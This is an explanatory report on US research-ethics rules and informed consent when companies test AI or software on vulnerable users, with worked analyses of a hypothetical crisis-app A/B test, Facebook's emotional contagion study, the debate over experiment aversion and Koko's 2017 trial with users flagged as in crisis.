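# Research ethics and informed consent when experimental AI is deployed to vulnerable people

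## What counts as research on people, and who must ask for consent

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after someone has explained its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Doctors and psychologists who run studies have had to obtain it for decades. Companies that run websites and apps mostly have not, although they routinely experiment on their users. Some of those experiments have involved people who were in distress, at risk of self-harm or living with an eating disorder, and the newer ones use AI chatbots or language models that draft replies. Often nobody asked the users for consent or had an outside committee review the plan.

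In the United States, where most of the well-known cases took place, the legal duty to ask for consent depends less on what happens to the user than on who pays for the work, who does it and what they intend to do with the results. Sending the same message to the same suicidal person can be regulated research in one setting and ordinary product development in another.

### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

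From 1932 to 1972, researchers at the US Public Health Service observed several hundred poor Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them to record how the disease progressed. The men did not know this was the purpose. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes an American Medical Association journal that groups Tuskegee with another scandal, at Willowbrook, where researchers deliberately infected institutionalised, mentally disabled children with hepatitis. After the press exposed Tuskegee, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created a commission to work out the ethics of research on people. The act also required institutions that wanted federal health research grants to set up review boards, and American law has tied ethical review to federal money ever since.

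The commission's *Belmont Report* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979) set out three principles. Respect for persons means that people should decide for themselves, and that those less able to do so are entitled to protection. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets its benefits (the Tuskegee men carried all of the burdens and got none of the benefits). In practice, these principles require informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and selecting subjects fairly, respectively.

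The commission also distinguished practice from research, and much of the later argument about software is about that distinction. It defined practice as what a professional does solely for the good of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation that it will work, and research as work that tests a hypothesis to reach general conclusions. If an activity involved both, the commission's general rule was that the whole activity should go to review. A company that assigns crisis messages at random is plainly not choosing them for the good of the individual user, but it does not usually think of itself as doing science either.

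### What the Common Rule covers

Unlike the Belmont principles, which are not binding by themselves, the Common Rule is the binding federal regulation on research with human subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the rule in 1991 and have revised it heavily only once, in 2017. Researchers have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019.

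The codified rule, HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." The word "designed" makes the definition depend on purpose, so two teams could do exactly the same thing to users and only one of them be doing research. The rule doesn't define "generalizable," but most people take it to mean knowledge that should hold beyond the particular people and product in the study.

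A living individual is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, and uses it. They are also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses or generates private information about them from which their identity is readily ascertainable. Intervention covers medical procedures, but it also includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, such as changing the text on their screen to see how they react.

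Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The general definition does not specify whose daily life. Somebody who is thinking about suicide already lives with a high level of danger, so using their daily life as the standard would make almost any experiment on them minimal risk, which seems perverse. The separate definition for research on prisoners avoids this problem by using healthy persons as the standard, and a careful reviewer would read the general definition the same way.

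An institutional review board (IRB), known in many countries as an ethics committee, reviews the research. It has at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can later stop a study if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may overrule an approval but not a refusal.

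### What consent involves, and when a board can waive it

Under the Common Rule, researchers must tell each person:

- that this is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen and which procedures are experimental;
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
- the benefits that the person or others can reasonably expect;
- any alternative treatments or procedures that might suit the person better;
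- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential;
- if the risk is more than minimal, whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries;
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving costs the person nothing they are otherwise entitled to;
- whether other researchers may later use the data with identifiers removed.

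Researchers must also present the key information first, in language the person understands, and give the person a real opportunity to think it over. They may not include wording that appears to waive subjects' legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. An app's terms of service that mention using data "for research" on page nine and include a liability waiver on page eleven would fail nearly all of these requirements. Disclosure, which means telling people that AI wrote a message or that they are in a test, provides some of the required information but doesn't give them a choice about taking part.

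A board can nevertheless waive consent altogether. It must find, and document, that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that nobody could practicably carry it out without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work without identifiers. Finally, the researchers should tell people about the study afterwards whenever that is appropriate. These conditions are cumulative, so a study of more than minimal risk cannot get this waiver however useful or inconvenient it is. (Emergency research has its own narrow exception, which belongs with the proposed standards later on.)

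Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the rule. The exemption closest to an online experiment covers "benign behavioral interventions." These are brief, harmless and painless tasks, such as playing an online game, that researchers have no reason to think people will find offensive or embarrassing. The exemption covers only adults who agree in advance to take part and, if the study involves deception, to be misled. A secret test of AI messages on people who write in about self-harm fails several of these conditions.

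### Who is vulnerable

HHS's regulations give added protection to pregnant women (together with fetuses and newborns), prisoners, and children. Research with children generally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's own assent. Beyond these groups, a board must ensure that a study has extra safeguards whenever some of its subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The rule's examples include people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. A board can extend the protection to others, but the rule doesn't specifically name people with a mental illness or people in a suicidal crisis.

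Lists of vulnerable groups are a poor guide to who can give informed consent. A healthy 35-year-old lawyer belongs to none of the groups, but alone and desperate at two in the morning, she may be unable to weigh up a consent form. A week later she may be perfectly able to. Many people with a diagnosis of depression can decide about a study as well as anyone, and it would be insulting to presume otherwise. A user is also under pressure to agree if she believes that saying no means losing the only service that answers at two in the morning, even if nobody at the company intends that pressure.

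The newer view is therefore that vulnerability depends on the situation. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an international statement of ethics for medical research, now treats vulnerability as arising from either fixed characteristics or changing circumstances. Under the declaration, researchers must weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them, and give those they include suitable support and protection. The research should also address those people's health needs. This approach seems right for crisis services, since researchers can't find out whether a chatbot helps people in crisis by testing it only on people who aren't. However, the declaration is a professional code, so a software company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

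US policy may be moving the other way. HHS has announced that it is considering revising the Common Rule to reduce the burden on investigators, boards and institutions, partly by widening exemptions. Gill, a fierce critic of the plan, points to a notice that HHS also wants to change the definition of undue influence, the phrase that the protection of unlisted groups depends on. HHS argues that the changes would redirect protective effort toward high-risk research. As of September 2026, it was still working on the proposal and had published no text, so it is not yet clear which studies would escape review.

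### Why most companies and charities fall outside

All of this applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that funds its own tests from revenue or investment is not covered. Neither is a charity that lives on donations, although charities are more likely to hold a government grant and should check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules on consent and review. These apply whoever is paying, but only to clinical studies of drugs, medical devices and the other products it regulates. Makers of a wellness app who seek no FDA decision and make no medical claims will usually treat those rules as irrelevant.

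A company can say that its experiment was quality improvement rather than research, because it only wanted to know which version of its own product worked better and did not aim to produce generalizable knowledge. This is sometimes true, but it is hard to believe when the same company writes up the result as a finding about how people in distress respond to AI. Publication alone does not settle the matter, since a company can describe an honest product change in public and can keep real research secret. For a privately funded company, the distinction matters less, because without a federal link the Common Rule does not apply even to activity that is human subjects research in every ordinary sense. The rule's main sanction, suspending or ending federal support, would also have no effect on such a company.

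In 2015, regulators proposed extending the Common Rule to clinical trials regardless of funding, if they took place at an institution with federal support for other human research, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Common Rule Research Alert*. COGR (2015), an association of research universities, strongly urged the government to drop the extension, and the final rule omitted it (Federal Register, 2017). Even the proposal would not have covered a start-up with no federally supported research.

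State law fills part of the gap. Some states regulate research beyond what federal agencies require, as the National Academies noted in *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), and the Common Rule leaves those laws in force. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the work. Any company can also hire an independent IRB, though it usually doesn't have to.

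### How a university can study a test without reviewing it

Many universities have their own policies requiring review of their employees' research, regardless of funding. Duke University Health System's *Research Subject to the DUHS HRPP* (2026), for example, covers research that any employee or agent conducts or directs using Duke's property or facilities. Its exceptions include work in which Duke's review board finds that the institution is not "engaged" in human subjects research.

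The term "engaged" comes from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the Common Rule. Under OHRP's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research*, a university is engaged if its people intervene with or interact with subjects for the research, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. It is not engaged merely because its people tell prospective subjects that a study exists or help write the paper.

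Under OHRP's *Guidance on Research Involving Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*, analysing records in which a code has replaced the names does not involve human subjects if nobody collected the records specifically for the present project by interacting with people, and if the investigators cannot readily work out who the people are. An agreement that whoever holds the key to the code will never release it is enough to meet the second condition. So a company can run an experiment on its users for its own reasons, replace the names with codes and give the file to a professor, and the university can correctly rule that the professor is not doing human subjects research. The professor then needs no consent from anyone, even though the board has in effect reviewed only the data and nobody has reviewed the experiment.

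Either condition for this route can fail. One fails if the professor helped design the experiment to get the data, because the data were then collected for the present project. The other, on identity, is easy to break by accident. OHRP counts everyone who takes part in the research as an investigator, so if a company scientist who holds the key also joins the analysis or becomes a co-author, the study again involves identifiable people. The same happens if a researcher unexpectedly recognises someone. From then on, OHRP treats the work as involving human subjects, so it needs review, and consent or a waiver, unless it is exempt. OHRP also recommends that institutions name in advance who has the authority to make these rulings, so that a researcher doesn't decide alone.

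This route is especially doubtful for messages from people in crisis, because they are full of names, places and events that remain after the account number is removed. The Congressional Research Service reports a wider concern that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous information. Federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

### A worked example: the crisis app

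Suppose 20,000 people in distress write to a company's app each month, and a language model writes the supportive replies. The company has a new model and decides to run an A/B test to find out whether it is better. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and measures what they do. This is the most common form of live test, meaning a trial of a new or changed AI system on real users of a working service.

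To compare an old model with a new one, software runs each user's account number through a function whose output is effectively random, and uses the result to assign the user to the old model (group A) or the new one (group B). The same user always lands in the same group. Because chance decides who gets which model, the two groups should be alike in every other respect, so any difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the model. The users don't know that they have been divided into groups.

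Say that 60% of the 10,000 people in group A rate their conversation as helpful, and 62% of the 10,000 in group B. The standard error of that gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce, is

√(0.61 × 0.39 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The gap is almost three standard errors, above the usual threshold of about two. The company concludes that the new model is better and gives it to everyone.

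Suppose the new model also doubles the rate of some serious harm, from one user in 1,000 to two. The company should expect about 10 cases in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of only 1.8 standard errors. A test that easily detects a small rise in satisfaction would miss this doubling about half the time, even if the company learned of every case. In practice, it would rarely learn what happened to users who stopped writing to the app.

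If the company pays for the test with its own money, works alone and makes no medical claim, the Common Rule doesn't require it to have a board review the test, get consent from these 20,000 people or notify them afterwards. It still has to obey consumer and privacy law, and any state research law that applies.

If the National Institutes of Health pays for the trial, the company must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rule, and a board must approve the trial before the first user enters it, as OHRP's *Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research* (2008) sets out. A company that receives the award directly counts as engaged in the research even if a contractor does all the work. Because the trial assigns people to interventions and measures a health-related outcome, it is also a clinical trial under the rule, and a copy of the consent form must go on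 a public federal website. A grant for something unrelated to the trial, such as translating the app into Spanish, would not trigger these requirements.

The company might ask the board to waive consent, but the board would have good grounds to refuse. The company's best argument is that a board should count only the risks that the research adds, and that the test adds none for group B because the company was going to release the new model anyway. This argument is serious, but it holds only if releasing the model untested would have been acceptable, which is in doubt when the users are suicidal. The company would also struggle to show that asking for consent is impracticable. A consent form in the middle of a crisis is a bad idea, but the app could ask people when they sign up or in a calmer week.

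If a university's researchers enrol people in a company's study and obtain their consent, the university is engaged in the research. Under a policy like Duke's, its researchers then need a board's approval even without federal funding. This duty falls on the university and its staff, but it affects the company indirectly, because the researchers cannot go ahead on terms that their board rejects. If the researchers only pass on a flyer about the study, the university is probably not engaged, and its policy may not require review.

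**A partner that only analyses the data.** The company runs the test on its own initiative, and a professor later receives coded records. If the professor did not help design the test and nobody on the research team can identify the users, the university can rule that this is not human subjects research. The users are in the same position as if the company had worked alone, but the paper carries a university's name, and readers may well assume that an ethics board reviewed what happened to them.

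If the company says that the new model treats depression or prevents suicide, it may be testing a medical device. FDA rules on consent and review would then apply, even if the trial is entirely privately funded. If the trial also has a federal grant, the company may have to follow both the FDA rules and the rules for federally funded research. The two sets are similar but not identical. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA proposed to align them in September 2022 and had not finished by April 2026.

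## Facebook's emotional contagion study and the dispute over A/B testing

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts that people's friends wrote, to see whether this changed the tone of those people's own posts. Most of the arguments about testing AI on unsuspecting users go back to this experiment, although it didn't involve a chatbot.

### What Facebook changed and what it measured

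Facebook's news feed shows people their friends' posts. Friends write more than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm was already choosing which posts to show before the emotional contagion study. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two Cornell University researchers described the study in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), published in PNAS, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

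The test covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. In one group, each time a user loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. The exact chance depended on the user's account number. In another group, Facebook hid negative posts in the same way. A hidden post could still appear the next time the user loaded the feed, and it stayed on the page of the friend who posted it. The test did not affect private messages.

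Each experimental group had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. Separate controls were needed because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts would remove about 4.7% of a feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts would remove about 2.2%.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones.

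The effects were tiny. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the average person would have needed about five weeks to write one positive word fewer. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues replied that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, and that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the defence that the experiment was too trivial to need consent.

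It is also unclear how much anyone's mood changed. The software would count "not happy" as positive, and a person whose friends all seem miserable may keep good news to themselves out of tact. An average over 155,000 people could also hide a much larger effect on a few of them, and the paper gives no separate results for people who were already depressed.

### What Cornell's board decided

Cornell's IRB ruled that the project did not come under the university's programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The board therefore never considered whether it was acceptable to manipulate people's feeds.

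This resembles the existing-data route described in the previous section but does not fit it well. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with running it and analysing the data. If the Cornell authors did their share of the design before the experiment ran, they could not use that route. But Cornell had a second argument. Its researchers had apparently neither altered anyone's feed nor handled identifiable records, and designing a study is not among the activities that make a university "engaged" under OHRP's guidance. The ruling may well have been correct, but the plan still received no independent review.

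In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), the law professor James Grimmelmann calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids review and consent by outsourcing enough of the work to an unregulated one. He treats stopping it as the most urgent reform.

PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a formal warning to readers that falls short of a retraction. Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. The editors stood by their decision to publish, but Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent with the principles" of informed consent and letting people opt out. If authors need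 only follow the Common Rule where it already binds whoever collected the data, the journal's policy adds nothing to the law.

### Why critics rejected the terms of service as consent

The paper stated that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy and that every user had given informed consent by agreeing to that policy. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) cites the clause the researchers relied on, which allows Facebook to use people's information for "internal operations", including testing and research. However, Kuhs (2016) writes in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing* that Facebook added those words four months after the experiment. The policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research.

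Adding the clause earlier would not have helped much. Kuhs points out that users cannot negotiate such policies and usually accept them unread, and that companies reserve the right to change them without notice. The Common Rule also requires researchers to explain far more than a general reference to research does. According to AcaWiki's summary of his article, Grimmelmann objected that people had no way to opt out, that Facebook included minors without telling their parents, and that nobody informed the participants afterwards.

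The only condition for inclusion given in the paper was using Facebook in English, so the study did not exclude people who were depressed or suicidal. If 5% of the 155,000 people shown fewer positive posts were depressed at the time, Facebook hid positive posts from nearly 8,000 depressed people.

A board could plausibly have approved the study with a waiver of consent if it had judged the risk to be minimal and insisted on excluding minors. Facebook would also have had to show that asking for consent was impracticable, which is debatable, since it could have recruited volunteers for feed experiments in general without revealing which posts it would hide. Its failure to tell participants afterwards is much harder to excuse, because it could have messaged each of them through their account.

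Some critics turned to consumer law. Grimmelmann and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, told the Federal Trade Commission that reasonable consumers would want to know about such research before deciding whether to use a service, MediaPost reported. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) notes that a later federal bill, the DETOUR Act, would have required notice and consent for behavioural experiments on users, including A/B tests.

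### The Maryland argument

Grimmelmann and Henry, who both taught at the University of Maryland, also argued that the experiment was illegal under the state law, passed in 2002, that extends the federal regulations to privately funded research. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* expressly overrides any provision that limits the reach of the federal rules. The Maryland Attorney General, whose office supported the bill, notes that the law also requires review boards to release their minutes to anyone who asks.

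In September 2014 the two professors asked the attorney general, Doug Gansler, to act against Facebook and OkCupid, a dating site that had deliberately paired some users with poor matches. Grimmelmann had asked both companies for their boards' minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which Grimmelmann took as an admission that neither had a board. Facebook denied breaking the law and said the Maryland requirements did not apply to research "conducted under these circumstances", according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*.

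The best counterargument is that Facebook's study was not "research" as Maryland law defines it. Maryland removed the funding condition but kept the federal definition, which requires that the work be designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, as the statutory text in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* confirms. The technology blog Techdirt, in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal*, argued that Facebook only wanted to improve its own service. It warned that on Grimmelmann's reading, a website would need a review board to compare two headlines.

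That worry seems overstated. A publisher that compares two headlines wants to know which one its own readers will click, which is not generalizable knowledge in the ordinary sense. Facebook's team tested a disputed psychological theory, with academics helping to design the study, and presented the result as the first experimental evidence of its kind. It is hard to argue that this was not research.

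It is uncertain whether a company in California conducts research "in Maryland" by changing what someone in Baltimore sees. Under the section reproduced in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general can go to court to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. Gansler promised to review the complaint, but no court appears to have ruled on the argument. The statute remains in force, so the same question would arise if a company tested a chatbot on Marylanders in crisis.

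### Facebook's internal review

Facebook denied any breach but told reporters in September 2014 that it was taking "a hard look" at its internal processes. The following month its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced new guidelines for research. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would carry out an enhanced review before any study of a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal matters, such as emotions. The company also promised to train its staff in research practice.

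Under these criteria, the news feed experiment would have gone to the panel, which is an improvement. But the panel consisted of employees, whereas an IRB must have at least one outside member. Facebook also did not promise to ask users for consent or to tell them afterwards. Other companies have hired outside boards, an option discussed later with the proposed standards.

### Meyer's defence of A/B testing

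Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought much of the outrage rested on a mistake, which she called the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015). Hardly anyone objects when companies change a product for everyone, as they constantly do, without asking and without knowing whether the change will help or hurt, but people complain of being treated as guinea pigs when a company gives the change to half its users to find out. Yet users consent in neither case, and the test gives nobody anything the company could not have imposed on everyone.

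In a favourite example, the education company Pearson randomly varied whether its software showed students encouraging messages. The press condemned the test, but students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had feared this reaction, it might have given everyone the messages and made its product worse. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025) similarly reports that Norwegian public agencies found it easier to roll out a programme with uncertain effects at large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could evaluate it.

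### Do people object to testing as such?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether the illusion exists. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, others that the director put them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. The badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

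The team found the same pattern among healthcare workers and, with a smaller gap, in six of seven non-medical scenarios. In four of the experiments, participants explained their ratings. Of those who had read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about an untested policy. The descriptions didn't mention consent in either case.

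Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, saw a statistical problem. Suppose that 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert is objectionable to 30% of them, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. The figures from Meyer and colleagues' seven non-medical scenarios show how much this could matter:

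| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | A plus B | Objected to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
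| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Objections to the test rarely outnumber the objections to the two policies added together, so dislike of one policy or the other could in principle explain all of them. But the sum overstates how many people dislike at least one policy, because some will dislike both. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore paired ratings from different participants to estimate how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. These estimates averaged 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiments, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They did not reanalyse the two medical scenarios, which they considered misleading for other reasons. In one, for instance, the hospital director withholds a potentially life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason.

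The same three researchers had already run six studies of corporate experiments. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when the experiment involved deception and participants had not consented.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by having each of 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, all except autonomous vehicles, the test scored below even the policy that the person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

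Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. For *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) and two colleagues at Aarhus University ran seven studies in several Western countries. They found the aversion when they repeated one original study exactly, but no general aversion in six versions with altered wording and questions, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that the team had changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of its measures did show the aversion. On balance, a sizeable minority of people do seem to dislike some tests more than the policies they compare, but how many depends heavily on the scenario and the wording.

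### When the defence works and when it fails

Even if people are inconsistent in the way Meyer describes, that does not show which of their two attitudes is wrong. They could become consistent by accepting more tests or by objecting to more untested changes. Meyer and colleagues say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Their claim covers cases in which neither option is objectionable or clearly better.

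Within those limits the argument is strong. Suppose a crisis service has two opening messages, and experienced counsellors have approved both but disagree about which is better. Choosing between them at random harms nobody compared with picking a favourite, and it might help later users.

The argument fails when the company should not be releasing the new version to everyone. In the previous section's example, a crisis app's new model doubles the rate of serious harm from one user in 1,000 to two without the company knowing. Among the app's 20,000 monthly users, there would be about 40 cases if everyone got the new model, 30 if the company tested it on half of them, and 20 if it kept the old one. Meyer compares the 30 with the 40, but someone who relies on the app has every reason to compare the 30 with the 20. If the new model were safer than the old one, delaying its release would instead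 lead to more deaths, so the company needs good evidence about the risk before it starts the test.

In the 2019 slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer argues that organisations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment, because they control what those audiences receive. These organisations do have a duty to find out what their policies do. But captive users cannot protect themselves by going elsewhere, which strengthens the case for asking their consent, or at least for limiting the risk and watching for harm. A test that measures only clicks or satisfaction cannot be justified as a way to learn whether a policy hurts people.

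Facebook's experiment falls somewhere in between. Hiding friends' happy posts might have helped users, since some researchers suspected that such posts made readers miserable, and the ranking algorithm already hid some posts. But few users would have accepted a permanent policy of hiding their friends' good news, and Dietvorst and colleagues believe that the famous corporate experiments caused outrage because they contained policies that were objectionable in themselves. Meyer's argument is a reasonable defence of randomising, but it doesn't excuse Facebook for leaving people to learn about the experiment from the press. For sensitive topics, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests using a platform on which researchers can obtain consent or, if advance notice would spoil the experiment, explain it to participants at the end.

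## Koko's randomised trials on people flagged as in crisis

Koko is a free service on which distressed people, many of them teenagers, support one another through messaging apps. In 2017 and 2022, it randomly varied what it showed to users who seemed to be in danger, and published the results with university psychologists. These users were far more vulnerable than the average Facebook user, but Koko's purpose was also much better than Facebook's, since it wanted to learn how to get people in crisis to accept help.

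### The service and its terms

Koko grew out of co-founder Rob Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab, according to Closegap, a partner organisation. A user opens a chat in an app such as Telegram or Facebook Messenger and writes a short post about something stressful, and other users reply with more hopeful ways of looking at it. Software and human moderators check these exchanges, but no clinician supervises them. A rule-based chatbot called KokoBot guides users through the service and can only send replies that people wrote in advance.

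Koko started as a company that sold safety services to social networks and later became a nonprofit. In an interview with Kantor (2025), *We have to reach young people where they are*, Morris said Koko now operates in 199 countries, is funded by philanthropy and fees from platforms, and is starting partnerships with makers of AI companion chatbots.

In 2017, new users had to accept terms that let Koko collect their posts and share them with third parties for research. By 2023 the terms also gave Koko a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and adapt whatever users wrote. Users who agree to let a service share their posts with researchers have not thereby agreed to let it choose at random what to show them when they are suicidal.

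### The 2017 trial

For six weeks in August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned everyone who signed up, 39,450 people, to a control group or a treatment group. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), explain that Koko did this with its existing A/B tool, which it mainly used to compare things like colour schemes.

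About 29,300 of these people posted something. Software estimated whether each writer might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or someone else. If it was more than 95% confident that a post described a crisis, it flagged the writer without human review. Otherwise three trained moderators judged the post, on average in under two minutes. Koko flagged 1,580 people in this way, or 5.4% of those who posted. On a large set of posts that trained coders had already labelled, about 90% of the software's crisis flags were right, but it caught only 64% of the crisis posts. Some users in similar trouble presumably got neither version of the help.

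KokoBot then asked the flagged users what was wrong. About two-thirds agreed that they were in crisis, and just over half of those said they had suicidal thoughts. Those who disagreed said that the software was mistaken or that they had been writing about someone else. The researchers kept them in the trial anyway, partly because people who fear the police have a reason to deny being in danger. The decision seems sound, since over 40% of the people in this group who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service.

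All 1,580 flagged users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using Koko as usual, while KokoBot asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services. Koko sent the 21.8% who answered "very likely" straight to the services, because the researchers thought delaying them would be unethical. The others saw a menu of reasons for not contacting a service. The most common choices were just wanting to chat (53.1%), not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). Tapping a reason brought up a short reply. Someone who didn't want the police called, for example, could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

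Five hours later, Koko sent a message asking whether the person had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered. Of these, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, against 39.8% of the control group. The number needed to treat is the number of people who must get the extra messages for one more person to use a crisis service. It equals one divided by the difference between the groups:

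1 / (0.489 − 0.398) = 1 / 0.091 ≈ 11.

This figure covers only the people who answered. The percentages correspond to 159 of 325 people in the treatment group and 130 of 327 in the control group, but Koko had flagged 775 people in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. If nobody who stayed silent used a service, the rates fall to 159/775 = 20.5% and 130/805 = 16.1%, and the number needed to treat is

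1 / (0.2052 − 0.1615) ≈ 23.

Either figure would be very good for a few lines of text that cost almost nothing to send, but both depend on assumptions about the 928 people who did not answer. The advantage would disappear if 20% of the non-respondents in the treatment group and 27% of those in the control group had used a service. There is no reason to expect such a pattern, and Jaroszewski and colleagues got nearly the same result when they filled in the missing answers statistically. But high-risk users were slightly less likely to reply, and the main outcome was use of services rather than self-harm, so the trial would probably have missed it if either version had led someone to hurt themselves.

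Koko recorded no ages, so nobody knows how many of the 1,580 were children. In a separate survey of 496 Koko users, the average age was 18.2, with a standard deviation of 5.8 years. Some much older users must have pulled that average up, which suggests that around half were minors. The trial's public registration, which the researchers filed eleven months after the trial ended, lists children as eligible. The usual requirement of a parent's permission would have been a real obstacle, because teenagers often fear that a caregiver will get involved without their agreement (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022, *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*).

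### What Harvard's board approved

Harvard's IRB approved the psychologists' analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data" under the existing-data route described in the first section. Jaroszewski and colleagues do not mention any ethical review of the experiment itself.

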